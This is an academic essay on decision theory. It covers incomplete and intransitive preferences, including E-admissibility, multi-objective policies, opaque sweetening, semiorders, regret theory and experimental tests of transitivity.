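Two natural rules can narrow a menu of options given a set of functions, whether the functions differ in their utilities or their probabilities. Maximality, in Walley's sense, removes an option only if some single rival does better under every function. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, E-admissibility, which keeps an option only if it is best, or tied for best, under at least one function. Every E-admissible option is also maximal, because no rival beats it under the function for which it is best.

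A maximal act need not be E-admissible. Suppose act f yields 1 if some event happens and 0 otherwise, act g yields 1 if the event doesn't happen and 0 otherwise, and act h yields 0.4 either way. If the event has probability p, the acts have expected values p, 1 − p and 0.4. The agent knows nothing about p, so its set of probabilities contains every value from 0 to 1. Act f does not beat h when p is below 0.4, and g does not beat h when p is above 0.6. Neither beats h at every value of p, so h is maximal. But the larger of p and 1 − p is always at least 0.5, so h is never best and is not E-admissible.

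Levi's rule seems right to reject h if we think of p as a number the agent could later learn, because whatever p turned out to be, the agent would wish they had chosen f or g. But the agent doesn't know which of the two they would prefer, and that is the argument for h. The worst expected value is 0 for f, 0 for g and 0.4 for h, so a cautious person who judges each act by its worst expected value picks h.

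The two rules no longer disagree if the agent can toss a fair coin between f and g. That mixture is worth 0.5 for every p, so it beats h under both rules. In general, the rules agree when the menu contains every such mixture and the set of probabilities is closed and convex, meaning it includes its limits and everything between any two members. They can disagree when randomising is impossible or when the person will not accept it, as a patient might refuse to let a coin decide between two operations.

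Each rule is sensitive to how the modeller chooses the set. If the modeller drops every probability below 0.41, f beats h at all the remaining ones, so h fails the test of maximality too, which it had passed only because of the most extreme probabilities. E-admissibility has a stranger defect, because its verdicts can change when the agent's preferences do not. Suppose a night train scores 9 on both of the traveller's utility functions, comfort and speed. The ordinary train beats it on one and the plane beats it on the other, so it is not E-admissible. If the modeller adds the average of the two functions, the night train scores 9 on the average while its rivals score 8, so it becomes E-admissible even though no preference between any two lotteries has changed. The usual remedy is to include all the weighted averages from the start.

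### Policies with more than one reward

The same split appears in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where a program receives a separate reward for each objective at each step. A designer can then keep price and travel time separate without deciding in advance how much money an hour of travel is worth. Each policy has an expected total reward for each objective. A policy is on the Pareto front if no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. A designer can instead take a weighted sum of these totals and keep only the policies that are best for some choice of weights.

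Every policy that is uniquely best for some weights is on the Pareto front, but a policy on the front may not be best for any weights. Suppose three policies earn (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two objectives. With weights w and 1 − w, they are worth w, 1 − w and 0.4, as with f, g and h. The third policy is on the front but is not best for any weights.

Weighting the objectives can miss far more than one policy. In Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test problem that Peter Vamplew and colleagues introduced, a submarine tries to collect valuable treasure quickly. It can collect a treasure worth 1 in one step, a treasure worth 124 in 19 steps, or one of eight others in between, such as 50 in 14 steps. All ten choices are on the Pareto front. But the treasure worth 50 beats the one worth 124 only if the penalty per step is more than 14.8, and it beats the one worth 1 only if the penalty is less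 than about 3.8. No penalty satisfies both conditions. No penalty makes any of the other seven in between the best choice either, so a designer who tries every possible weighting will find only the two extremes.

Whether the policies between the two extremes matter depends on what the user cares about. A submarine that chooses between the extreme policies by coin toss collects 62.5 in 10 steps on average, which is more treasure in less time than the policy that collects 24 in 13 steps. If the submarine makes many trips, the user loses nothing by ignoring the policies in between. But if it makes one trip and must return within 14 steps, the coin toss gives it an even chance of collecting a treasure worth 1 or missing the deadline, and the treasure worth 50 is clearly the best choice. So a designer who keeps only the policies that are best for some weighting assumes that the user cares about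 averages and trades them off at a constant rate.

### Finishing the choice

Either rule may leave several options, and an automated system still has to act. It could stay with the status quo unless an alternative is better under every function. Bewley assumed that people behave this way. At a price of €40, his traveller neither buys the strike insurance nor sells it if they already have it. This makes behaviour stable, but it gives much power to whoever sets the default, and a program that starts with h and cannot randomise will keep h.

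A system could instead pick at random. This avoids favouring the default and, with f and g, raises the worst expected value from 0 to 0.5. But the odds then depend on how the options are listed. If a booking site shows two nearly identical trains and one plane, and the traveller has no preference among them, a uniform draw picks a train two-thirds of the time.

Returning the remaining options to a person avoids both problems if the list is short, but it may be long. If a thousand options have independent random scores on each objective, the Pareto front contains on average about 7 of them with two objectives, about 29 with three, and about 76 with four.

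People choose between options they can't rank, and *Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) uses two relations to describe an agent that does this. One holds the rankings the agent is sure of, which are transitive but may be incomplete. The other records what the agent chooses from each pair, which is complete but may contain cycles. The choices must respect the sure rankings, so if the agent would choose x over y and is sure that y is at least as good as z, it would also choose x over z. Faced with a larger menu, the agent first discards every option that is surely worse than another. It then picks from the smallest group of remaining options that beats everything outside the group in pairwise choices. If the group contains a cycle, the agent may choose any of its members.

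This scheme applies the agent's sure judgements before its less certain ones. An automated system could do the same by treating a set of utility functions as the sure judgements and a person's past choices as the less certain ones.

### A dollar in one of two boxes

An agent that knows what each option brings can easily pick a maximal one, but gambles make it harder to say which options are maximal. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) presents a puzzle that philosophers now call opaque sweetening. You have no preference between two items, A and B, and adding a dollar to either would not change that. Someone tosses a coin to decide which item goes in which of two closed boxes, then adds a dollar to the right-hand box. You may take one box.

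| | A is in the left box | B is in the left box |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left box | A | B |
| Take the right box | B and $1 | A and $1 |

Hare gives arguments on both sides. In favour of taking the right box, the dollar is a reason to take it and you know of no reason to take the left one. Hare also compares the choice to one with a single box, which holds A or B according to a coin toss and which you could have with or without a dollar. You would clearly have to take the dollar. The two-box case offers the same chances, since the left box gives an even chance of A or B, and the right box gives an even chance of A with a dollar or B with a dollar.

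The opposing argument is that no outcome favours the right-hand box, because you are choosing either between A and B plus a dollar or between B and A plus a dollar, and you have no preference in either case. If you could look inside, you would feel free to take either box, so it's odd that not looking should take that freedom away.

Hare leans towards the view that the agent must take the right box, because of a rule he calls prospectism. It permits an act if and only if the act has the highest expected utility on some way of completing the agent's preferences. This is in effect E-admissibility applied to utilities. On every completion, the left box is worth half of A plus half of B, and the right box is worth that plus something for the dollar, so the left box is never best.

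Bales and colleagues think any adequate theory must permit the left box as well. Under their principle, Competitiveness, an act is permissible if in every state its outcome is no worse than any alternative's outcome. They apply the principle only where the choice of act does not affect how likely the states are. The left box qualifies because it gives A in one column of the table, which is not worse than B with a dollar, and B in the other, which is not worse than A with a dollar.

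They also attack the arguments for taking the right box. To counter the claim that the dollar is a decisive reason, they imagine a charity offering two boxes to someone whose clothes have burned. A coin toss determines which box contains a voucher for a suit shop and which contains a voucher for casual clothes. The charity adds a dollar to the right box and, if the coin lands heads, a suit to both. On heads, the left box has the casual voucher and a suit, a combination this person wants far more than anything that includes the suit-shop voucher. Taking the left box is clearly sensible. Yet item by item, both boxes offer the same chance of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right one has the dollar. So we can't simply count the parts of an outcome as separate reasons. The example is not an objection to prospectism, which evaluates whole outcomes and also permits the left box here.

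Their second objection does concern prospectism. If a die replaces the coin, and A goes into the right box only on a six, then the left box probably holds A. Some completions rank A so far above B that the left box is best, so prospectism permits either box. But in the one-box case, you must take the dollar whatever the odds. Bales and colleagues find it suspicious that prospectism treats the two cases alike only when the odds are exactly even. The objection is weaker if the gap between A and B is limited. If no completion puts them more than $20 apart, prospectism requires the right box as long as the chance that it holds A is between 47.5 and 52.5 per cent.

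### Does it matter which state brings which prize?

Most of the recent literature favours taking the dollar. In *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017), Ralf Bader argues that agents should follow stochastic dominance even when some outcomes are not comparable. Francis and Gustafsson agree in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025), and reply to the argument from looking inside the boxes. Suppose a coin flip determines which of two boxes holds A with a dollar and which holds A alone. You know that you wouldn't be indifferent between the boxes if you looked inside, but you should be indifferent before you look. So knowing that you would have an attitude with full information doesn't always justify adopting it now.

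They then argue directly that you should not care which side of the coin brings A and which brings B. The argument relies on transitivity and on Savage's sure-thing principle, under which you compare two gambles by ignoring the states where they have the same outcome. Suppose you don't mind which of two equally likely states brings an apple and which brings poison, and feel the same about an orange and poison. Now take three equally likely states that bring an apple, an orange and poison, in that order. You can swap the apple with the poison, then the poison with the orange, then the poison with the apple, without making the gamble better or worse. The poison ends up where it started, but the apple and the orange have switched places. So you shouldn't mind which state brings the apple and which brings the orange.

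For the boxes, this means the left box is exactly as good as an imaginary box that holds B whenever the left box holds A, and A whenever the left box holds B. The right box is a dollar better than the imaginary box in both states, so by transitivity it is better than the left box too. A defender of Competitiveness has to reject the sure-thing principle or claim that it can matter which side of a coin brings the apple and which brings the poison. I find neither option attractive, since even people with complete preferences rely on the sure-thing principle and assume that the side of the coin doesn't matter.

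Bales and colleagues also propose a stronger principle, which requires you to choose a competitive act over one that isn't competitive. Francis and Gustafsson show that a principle of this kind produces cyclic preferences. For example, suppose three gambles have these outcomes in three equally likely states, where A+ is A plus a dollar: G1 brings A+, B and A; G2 brings A, A+ and B; and G3 brings B, A and A+. G1 is better than G2 in one state and unranked in the other two, so the principle requires you to prefer G1. For the same reason, it requires you to prefer G2 to G3, and G3 to G1. The weaker principle avoids this objection because it permits competitive acts without requiring them.

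Stochastic dominance needs a more careful definition when some outcomes are unranked. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, reports a problem that the philosopher Jeffrey Sanford Russell found in the usual definition. Suppose you can't rank two apples against two oranges. One lottery gives a 70 per cent chance of two of each and otherwise nothing. Another gives equal chances of two apples, two oranges, or two of each. Under the usual definition, the first lottery is better despite its 30 per cent chance of nothing, because it gives a higher chance of at least two apples, of at least two oranges, and of both. The repaired definition splits both lotteries into portions and pairs portions of equal probability. One lottery is better if each of its portions gives an outcome at least as good as its partner's, and at least one gives a better outcome. The right-hand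 box still counts as better under this definition, since we can pair A with A+ and B with B+.

### A gamble with no preferred prize

Taking the dollar does not settle every gamble over unranked prizes. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2023) imagines Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks and always wants more of each. She has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two marbles for four matchsticks. The same is true of trading two matchsticks for four marbles. Mira can then play the Hard Game, in which a coin toss decides which of the two trades she makes. On average the game brings her one extra matchstick and one extra marble, which she would gladly accept as a gift, but she prefers neither of the possible results to what she has now.

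Under Lederman's axiom of negative dominance, an agent that prefers one gamble to another must prefer some prize of the first to some prize of the second. This is uncontroversial when preferences are complete. If Mira satisfies the axiom, she cannot prefer the Hard Game to what she has.

The axiom conflicts with independence. Suppose Mira is risk-neutral and values each extra marble as much as the previous marble, and each extra matchstick as much as the previous matchstick. We can write her gains as (matchsticks, marbles).

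1. An even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0) is exactly as good to her as no gamble, and so is an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4). By independence, so is a gamble that gives each of the four results a quarter of the time.
2. Now improve two of the results, by adding four marbles to (−4, 0) and four matchsticks to (0, −4). The gamble gives equal chances of (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4) and (4, −4), and Mira must prefer it to no gamble.
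3. An even chance of (−4, 4) or (0, 4) varies only in matchsticks, so it is exactly as good to her as (−2, 4). Likewise, an even chance of (4, 0) or (4, −4) is as good as (4, −2). By independence, the improved gamble is as good as an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2), which is the Hard Game.

So Mira must prefer the Hard Game to what she has, and negative dominance says she must not.

A set of utility functions explains the preference. Suppose each function assigns a matchstick a positive value a and a marble a positive value b. The Hard Game is worth a + b, which is positive under every function. Gaining four matchsticks for two marbles is worth 4a − 2b, which is negative if b is more than twice a. Gaining four marbles for two matchsticks is worth 4b − 2a, which is negative if a is more than twice b. Both conditions can't hold at once, so every function ranks at least one of the prizes above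 what Mira has, but neither prize ranks above it under all of them.

Opaque sweetening is different because it depends on which state brings which item. Swapping heads and tails in the Hard Game changes nothing, and stochastic dominance gives no reason to play it, since neither prize is better than what Mira has. Someone could therefore take the dollar and still decline the game.

Competitiveness also permits Mira to decline, but Lederman uses her tastes to argue against that principle. Suppose she must choose between two gambles on a coin toss. In one, she loses four matchsticks on heads and gains four on tails. In the other, she loses two marbles on heads and gains four on tails. The matchstick gamble is as good to her as getting nothing, and the marble gamble is as good as a free marble, so she should prefer the marble gamble. But she may well have no preference between losing four matchsticks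 and losing two marbles, and she may well not prefer gaining four marbles to gaining four matchsticks. Competitiveness would then let her choose the matchstick gamble.

### What to give up

Francis and Gustafsson would give up negative dominance. They describe a choice between a job that pays $160,000 with 35 days of holiday and a mystery package with an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The mystery package averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is worse on both counts. Someone who values money and holiday at constant rates would reasonably prefer the plain offer, even if they didn't prefer it to either of the mystery package's possible outcomes. Francis and Gustafsson think negative dominance makes people care about overall rankings for their own sake, when what matters is the money and the holiday.

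Lederman explores giving up independence instead. His alternative values a gamble at its average if the agent can rank all the possible results, and it keeps both stochastic dominance and negative dominance. He proves that these principles are consistent, at least in the simple case where more of one good never makes up for less of the other. But the four-way gamble in step 1 is no longer as good as nothing, although each half of it is. Violations of independence are usually defended on the grounds that people put extra value on security, but that doesn't explain this one. He also found no simple formula for the resulting preferences, which is a serious drawback for anyone building a system to compute them. By contrast, Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, show that any reflexive relation that satisfies independence has some form of expected utility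 representation, even without completeness, transitivity or continuity.

The same conflict arises even if Mira is not neutral about risk. Lederman derives it from the weaker assumption that she has some fair price for every gamble that involves only marbles or only matchsticks. The conflict disappears if the set contains every utility function that increases in both goods, but then she has no fixed attitude even to a simple bet on marbles. The last resort is to require rational preferences to be complete. Lederman calls this the "nuclear option", and he is not fully satisfied with any of the alternatives.

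A designer who gives a system a set of utility functions and tells it to act when they all agree has in effect rejected negative dominance. The system may accept a gamble on someone's behalf even though that person prefers neither prize to what they have. This is easier to defend when the gambles are small and frequent. If Mira plays the Hard Game once, she is certain to end up with fewer marbles or fewer matchsticks, but if she plays it a hundred times, she has about a 99.9 per cent chance of ending up with more of both.

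## Preference cycles and other failures of transitivity

A set of utility functions may leave some options unranked, but the rankings it gives are always transitive. People's rankings may not be transitive. Someone may overlook differences that are each too small to notice but large when added up. Someone with transitive but incomplete preferences may fill the gaps in a way that makes their choices form a cycle. Someone else may really prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. Only the last person has a preference cycle, but the choices of the other two can look much the same.

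### Differences too small to notice

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce described a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. An experimenter prepares 401 cups, the first with one cube's weight of sugar and each later cup with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. The person can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so they have no preference between them, but they still prefer the first cup to the last. If having no preference meant that two cups were exactly equal in value, 400 ties in a row would make the first and last cups equal too.

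Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, modelled people who cannot detect small differences in utility by adding a threshold to the utility function. A person prefers x to y exactly when u(x) is greater than u(y) + 1, where 1 stands for the smallest difference they can detect. Luce called the resulting order a semiorder. Preference is still transitive, because if u(x) exceeds u(y) by more than 1 and u(y) exceeds u(z) by more than 1, then u(x) exceeds u(z) by more than 2. But lack of preference is not transitive, because a person can have no preference between x and y, or between y and z, and still prefer x to z.

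Whether completeness or transitivity fails here depends partly on how the modeller records neighbouring cups. If they are recorded as ties, the person's preferences are complete but not transitive, and if they are recorded as unranked, the preferences are transitive but not complete. The small-improvement test favours treating them as unranked, since slightly improving one cup need not make the person prefer it to its neighbour.

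Thresholds can explain only some of the gaps that conflicting values produce. Suppose a traveller prefers a discounted train to the full-price train but can't rank either against the plane. With a threshold of 1 point, these preferences fit scores of 1.2 for the discounted train, 0 for the full-price train and 0.6 for the plane. Now suppose the traveller prefers a train with a second discount to the train with one, but still can't rank any of the three trains against the plane. The cheapest train must then score more than 2 points above the most expensive, so the plane can't be within 1 point of both.

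In *How vague can one be?*, Manzini and Mariotti (2004) study a more flexible model in which the threshold depends on the less preferred option. It can describe the traveller with two discounts. But it can't describe someone who prefers the cheaper of two trains and the cheaper of two planes but can't rank either train against either plane. In their model, this person must prefer the cheaper train to the more expensive plane or the cheaper plane to the more expensive train. A pair of utility functions, one for comfort and one for speed, can describe these preferences.

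### Cycles that come from filling gaps

The traveller with a preferential gap between train and plane could make cyclic choices without having cyclic preferences, by choosing the train one day and the plane another. Mandler's *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005) treats such choices as rational.

A fixed rule for filling gaps in preferences can also produce a cycle. In an example from Manzini and Mariotti, someone compares policies by fairness and turns to efficiency only when fairness gives no ranking. Policy a is fairer than policy c, but fairness doesn't rank policy b against either. Policy c is more efficient than b, which is more efficient than a. The person therefore chooses a over c, c over b, and b over a. The fairness and efficiency rankings are each transitive, but the person creates a cycle by applying the rule to each pair separately. They could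 avoid it by using a single ranking of all three policies that keeps a above c.

Another common way to fill a gap is to keep what one already has. In a 1989 experiment by the economist Jack Knetsch, 89 per cent of students who received a mug kept it when offered a chocolate bar in exchange, and 90 per cent of those who received the bar kept it. Behavioural economists usually explain such results by saying that owning something changes a person's preferences. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this treats one person as several agents, so we can no longer judge whether their decisions make them better or worse off. Unchanging preferences with a gap between the mug and the bar also explain this behaviour. *Choices without preferences* (2025) explains other apparent anomalies in the same way, such as the sunk cost effect, in which people persist with a project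 because of what they have already spent on it.

If gaps in people's preferences cause some of their inconsistent choices, people should choose more consistently when they are allowed to defer. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues tested this with real goods in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*. One group had to choose from every menu, while the other could pay a small cost to defer. The second group's choices were generally more consistent, and a model with incomplete preferences explained that group's behaviour better than the standard model of rational choice did. This is good evidence that forced choice makes people look less consistent than they are, but it doesn't prove that their preferences had gaps. People with complete preferences who sometimes make mistakes might also defer the closest decisions, where mistakes are most likely.

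In principle, changing the default can distinguish a preferential gap from a preference. A person who keeps the mug only because they already have it will keep the bar if they start with the bar, while a person who prefers the mug will swap the bar for it.

### Majorities of criteria and majorities of people

Suppose someone scores three flats from 0 to 2 on rent, location and size, with higher scores better.

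| | Rent | Location | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Flat B | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Flat C | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Suppose someone choosing between three flats prefers whichever is better on most criteria. They prefer A to B for its rent and size, B to C for its rent and location, and C to A for its location and size. These preferences form a cycle, and none of them depends on a gap in preferences or on a difference too small to notice.

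Counting criteria in this way is half of outranking, a common method in multi-criteria analysis. In the ELECTRE family of methods, associated with Bernard Roy, one option outranks another if enough criteria support it and it isn't too far behind on any single criterion. Suppose a deficit of 2 on any criterion is enough to veto a ranking. Flat A is 2 behind B on location, B is 2 behind C on size, and C is 2 behind A on rent, so the veto blocks every ranking in the cycle. The reverse rankings fail because they lack a majority, which leaves all three pairs incomparable.

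A veto does not always remove a cycle. If we multiply all the scores by 0.9, the largest deficit is 1.8, so no veto applies and the cycle returns. A veto can also break transitivity where majorities alone would preserve it. Suppose three flats score (3, 3, 0), (2, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2). The first outranks the second and the second outranks the third, each with a deficit of only 1. But the first is 2 behind the third on size, so a veto stops it from outranking the third. The resulting relation has no cycle, but it isn't a partial order. Cailloux and Destercke corrected a related claim in their own account of outranking. They had written that the supporting criteria would produce a weak order, and later gave the scores of flats A, B and C as a counterexample.

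The example of the flats has the same structure as a voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If we replace the criteria with three voters, the first ranks the flats A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, although each voter's ranking is consistent. If three voters rank three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings produce a cycle, or one in 18.

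Groups therefore face a choice between two kinds of failure. Nishimura and Ok observe that the two standard ways to define a group's preferences are unanimity, which leaves gaps, and majority rule, which can produce cycles. Adding a veto to majority rule moves it part of the way towards unanimity.

### When large differences count for more

A majority rule ignores the size of differences, but giving large differences too much weight can also produce a cycle. This can happen in regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982. In this theory, people compare what they would get from one gamble with what they would have got from the other in the same state of the world, and they give large disappointments disproportionate weight.

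Consider three tickets whose payoffs depend on which of three equally likely states occurs.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ticket | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Green ticket | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Blue ticket | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a difference of 1 has weight 1 and a difference of 2 has weight 3. Green is behind red by 1 in states 1 and 2 and ahead by 2 in state 3. Its average weighted advantage is (−1 − 1 + 3)/3, or 1/3, so the person prefers green to red. Blue is behind green by 1 in states 1 and 3 and ahead by 2 in state 2, so the person prefers blue to green. Red is behind blue by 1 in states 2 and 3 and ahead by 2 in state 1, so the person prefers red to blue.

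The same cycle arises whenever a difference of 2 weighs more than twice as much as a difference of 1. If it weighs exactly twice as much, the person has no preference among the tickets. If it weighs less than twice as much, the cycle runs the other way, and the person prefers the ticket in each pair that does better in most states. Under expected utility theory, the tickets are equally good whatever the utility function, because each gives an equal chance of 1, 2 or 3.

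In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky considered people who compare two options one dimension at a time, weigh each difference, and add up the results. The dimensions may be criteria, as with the flats, or states of the world. He proved that with three or more dimensions, these preferences are certain to be transitive only if the weight of a difference is proportional to its size on every dimension. In that case, the person would reach the same preferences by scoring each option separately and comparing the scores. With two dimensions, the functions that turn differences into weights may be curved, as long as they are the same up to a change of units.

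A person who prefers whichever of two independent gambles is more likely to pay more can also have cyclic preferences. Suppose gamble A pays 2, 4 or 9, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7, with each gamble's payoffs equally likely. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9, although all three pay 5 on average. This is an instance of the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox, which *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) uses to question the assumption that preferences are transitive.

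Someone could defend the regretful person by saying that it is reasonable to care about what one has missed. On this view, "2 when I could have had 3" is a different outcome from "2 when I could have had 1". Red when the alternative is green is then a different option from red when the alternative is blue, and the preferences no longer form a cycle. Broome has pointed out that this defence threatens to leave transitivity with no force, since we could explain away any cycle by describing the options more finely. Transitivity rules out any preferences only if we first decide which differences between outcomes it is reasonable to care about.

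### Evidence from people's choices

Tversky's experiments tested a simple rule that ignores small differences. An employer might choose the candidate with the higher IQ score, but choose the more experienced one when the scores are within 3 points of each other. If candidate A scores 120 and has the most experience, B scores 123 and has less, and C scores 126 and has the least, the employer prefers A to B and B to C. But the employer prefers C to A, because a difference of 6 points is too large to ignore.

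In the main experiment, the options were five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each prize as a number but each probability only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. Tversky expected some of them to choose the larger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the table, but the higher probability of winning when the gambles were far apart. He gave 18 Harvard undergraduates a short test and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between the two gambles in each of the ten pairs 20 times.

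Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if the person chose it more than half the time. By this standard, six of the eight participants had intransitive preferences, and he found the violations statistically significant for five. One participant chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but chose e over a 85 per cent of the time.

The participants did not know they were doing this. One explained that he took the larger prize when the chances were close and the better chance when they weren't. When Tversky asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." In a second experiment, 15 students, selected from a group of 36, chose between college applicants, and their choices were intransitive in 31 per cent of the triples they compared. When one of them was shown his own cycles,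 he said he must have made a mistake. After Tversky explained the rule, the student called it a reasonable way to make choices. Savage, by contrast, had felt uncomfortable when he noticed a cycle in his own preferences and wanted to remove it.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that Tversky's standard is open to Condorcet's paradox, with a person's changing moods in place of voters. They imagine an academic who always meets her student at whichever of three places is nearest. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her preferences are transitive on any given day but change from day to day. Over the term, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time.

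They therefore ask whether a person's choices could come from any mixture of transitive orders, where the person may have a different order on each occasion. If so, the probabilities of choosing x over y, y over z and x over z must satisfy

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

The academic's choices just satisfy the triangle inequality, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the maximum it allows. Someone who chooses x over y 90 per cent of the time, y over z 90 per cent of the time and x over z only 70 per cent of the time violates it, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, even though their majority choices are transitive. For up to five options, a person's choices fit some mixture of strict orders exactly when every such inequality holds.

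The participant described above narrowly fails this test. Any order that puts e above a must reverse at least one of the four steps from a to e. The participant reversed those steps 25, 15, 20 and 15 per cent of the time, so a mixture of transitive orders would put e above a at most 75 per cent of the time. The observed figure was 85 per cent, but with only 20 choices per pair, the excess could easily be due to chance. Regenwetter and colleagues found that only one of Tversky's eight participants clearly violated the inequalities (p = 0.01), and another was borderline.

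They also ran a new study of 18 people, without selecting those prone to cycles. Each person chose 20 times between each pair of gambles in three sets of five: Tversky's gambles with the prizes adjusted for inflation, a set with equal expected values, and a set with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. In the 54 resulting sets of choices, they found two significant violations, both by the same person. That is about as many as one would expect by chance if nobody had intransitive preferences.

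This doesn't show that nobody did. Suppose a person has a firm preference cycle but slips a third of the time. They choose x over y, y over z and z over x two-thirds of the time each, exactly like the academic, and pass the test. Slips can also make a person with a fixed transitive order fail, if they make more mistakes on one pair than on the others. *Risky decision making* (2016) accordingly stresses the need to allow for mistakes as well as changing preferences. It also reports that several attempts to replicate Tversky's results found few people who followed his rule.

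The most thorough reanalysis gives more support to Tversky. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) combined his data with data from four replications, covering 116 people in total. For 26 of them, or 22 per cent, the best-supported model violated both Tversky's standard and the inequalities for mixtures. None of these 26 were among the 18 people in the Regenwetter study. The true share may be higher than 22 per cent, because the earlier studies had screened out another 26 people and never fully tested them. For most people with intransitive choices, a model that weighs all the differences fitted better than one that ignores small differences.

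Ranyard and colleagues also used pretests and people's choices in other tasks to predict whose majority choices would form cycles. The data supported a model with such cycles for 20 of the 29 people they expected to have them, but for only 5 of the other 31. Random slips would not produce this difference, which suggests that a minority of people compare these gambles in a way that reliably leads to cycles.

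We can't conclude that this minority have preference cycles. Tversky chose the gambles to produce intransitive choices, and participants had to choose one gamble from every pair. Someone with no preference between neighbouring gambles might take the larger prize just to settle the choice, as in Manzini and Mariotti's example, where efficiency decides when fairness doesn't. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend letting people say they have no preference, and report that choices collected this way also fit a mixture of weak orders. The best evidence for cycles would come from people who could decline to choose, still chose in a cycle, and stood by their choices after seeing the cycle.

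### Could "better than" itself form a cycle?

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin argue that even a person with no failings might have cyclic preferences, because some outcomes really do form a cycle in which each is better than the next. Their best-known arguments use a spectrum of cases. The first case is a year of agony. The second is a slightly milder pain that lasts three times as long, and it seems worse. Each later case is again slightly milder than the one before, lasts three times as long, and seems worse, until the last case is a mild ache. If this takes 50 steps, the ache lasts about 7 × 10²³ years. If "worse than" is transitive, the ache is worse than the year of agony. But Rachels and Temkin think that no mild ache, however long, could be worse than a year of agony, so they conclude that "worse than" is not transitive.

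Temkin explains how this could happen. On his view, the considerations that matter depend on which outcomes we compare. Duration matters most when we compare two similar pains, but intensity matters most when we compare agony with a mild ache. Tversky's participants reasoned similarly, attending to different features in different pairs. "Better than" must be transitive on a more familiar view of value, which holds that each outcome has some amount of goodness that depends only on what the outcome is like.

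Broome replies that transitivity is part of the meaning of comparative words. If Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carol, we know without measuring that Ann is taller than Carol. "Better than" is the comparative of "good", so it should be transitive too. Temkin can answer that this only settles how to use the word. Even if "better than" has to be transitive, we can still ask which of two outcomes we have more reason to choose, and the spectrum raises the same problem for that relation.

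Other critics accept the question but deny one of the judgements. If agony is worse than any amount of mild aching, and the ranking is transitive, at least one of the 50 steps must fail. One explanation is that extra duration matters less and less. If there is a limit to how bad a pain of each intensity can be, however long it lasts, then tripling an already enormous duration adds almost nothing, and a slightly milder pain that lasts three times as long is not worse. This explanation has its own drawback, because at some point a pain must be less bad than a slightly stronger one even if the milder pain lasts a million times as long.

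Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve compared the argument to Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise. For every pain, there may be some milder one that would be worse if it lasted long enough, but the reductions in intensity may have to keep shrinking. A series of pains with intensities of 100, 90, 85, 82.5 and so on never falls below 80, so it never reaches a mild ache. Rachels and Temkin can avoid this objection by fixing a finite number of steps in advance, but then the judgement must hold at every one of those steps, not just for some sufficiently small reduction.

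If the ranking has gaps, it can be transitive without any step at which the verdict switches straight from "worse" to "less bad". Perhaps each longer, milder pain is worse than the one before it near the start of the spectrum, but adjacent pains somewhere in the middle are unranked. Vagueness could play the same role, as in Elson's comparison of Chang's chain of sculptors to a heap of sand. Either explanation implies that at least one step that seems clearly worse is not clearly worse. That is easier to accept than a cycle in value, since nobody has reliable intuitions about pains that last longer than the universe has existed.

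### Scoring pairs of options

Fishburn doubted that a rational person must avoid cyclic preferences, and Manzini and Mariotti tried to answer him with a principle about postponing decisions. They argue that if you prefer a to b and c to d, you should prefer keeping your options open between a and c to keeping them open between b and d. If you prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, applying the principle twice implies that you prefer keeping all three options open to keeping the same three options open, which is impossible. This argument is unlikely to persuade someone who accepts cycles. The reason for the principle is that whatever you choose from the worse pair, you could choose something you prefer from the better pair. But in a cycle, whichever of the three options you choose, you could choose another of the three that you prefer. A defender of cycles will therefore say that this reason isn't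 enough to make one set of options preferable to another.

Fishburn developed a theory of utility that allows cycles. Instead of giving each option a score, it gives each pair a score φ(x, y), which is positive if the agent prefers x to y, negative if they prefer y to x, and zero if they prefer neither. Swapping the options reverses the sign:

φ(x, y) = −φ(y, x).

This property is called skew-symmetry. To compare two lotteries p and q, we imagine drawing an option from each independently and take the average score:

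φ(p, q) = Σₓ Σᵧ p(x) q(y) φ(x, y).

Ordinary expected utility is the special case in which φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y).

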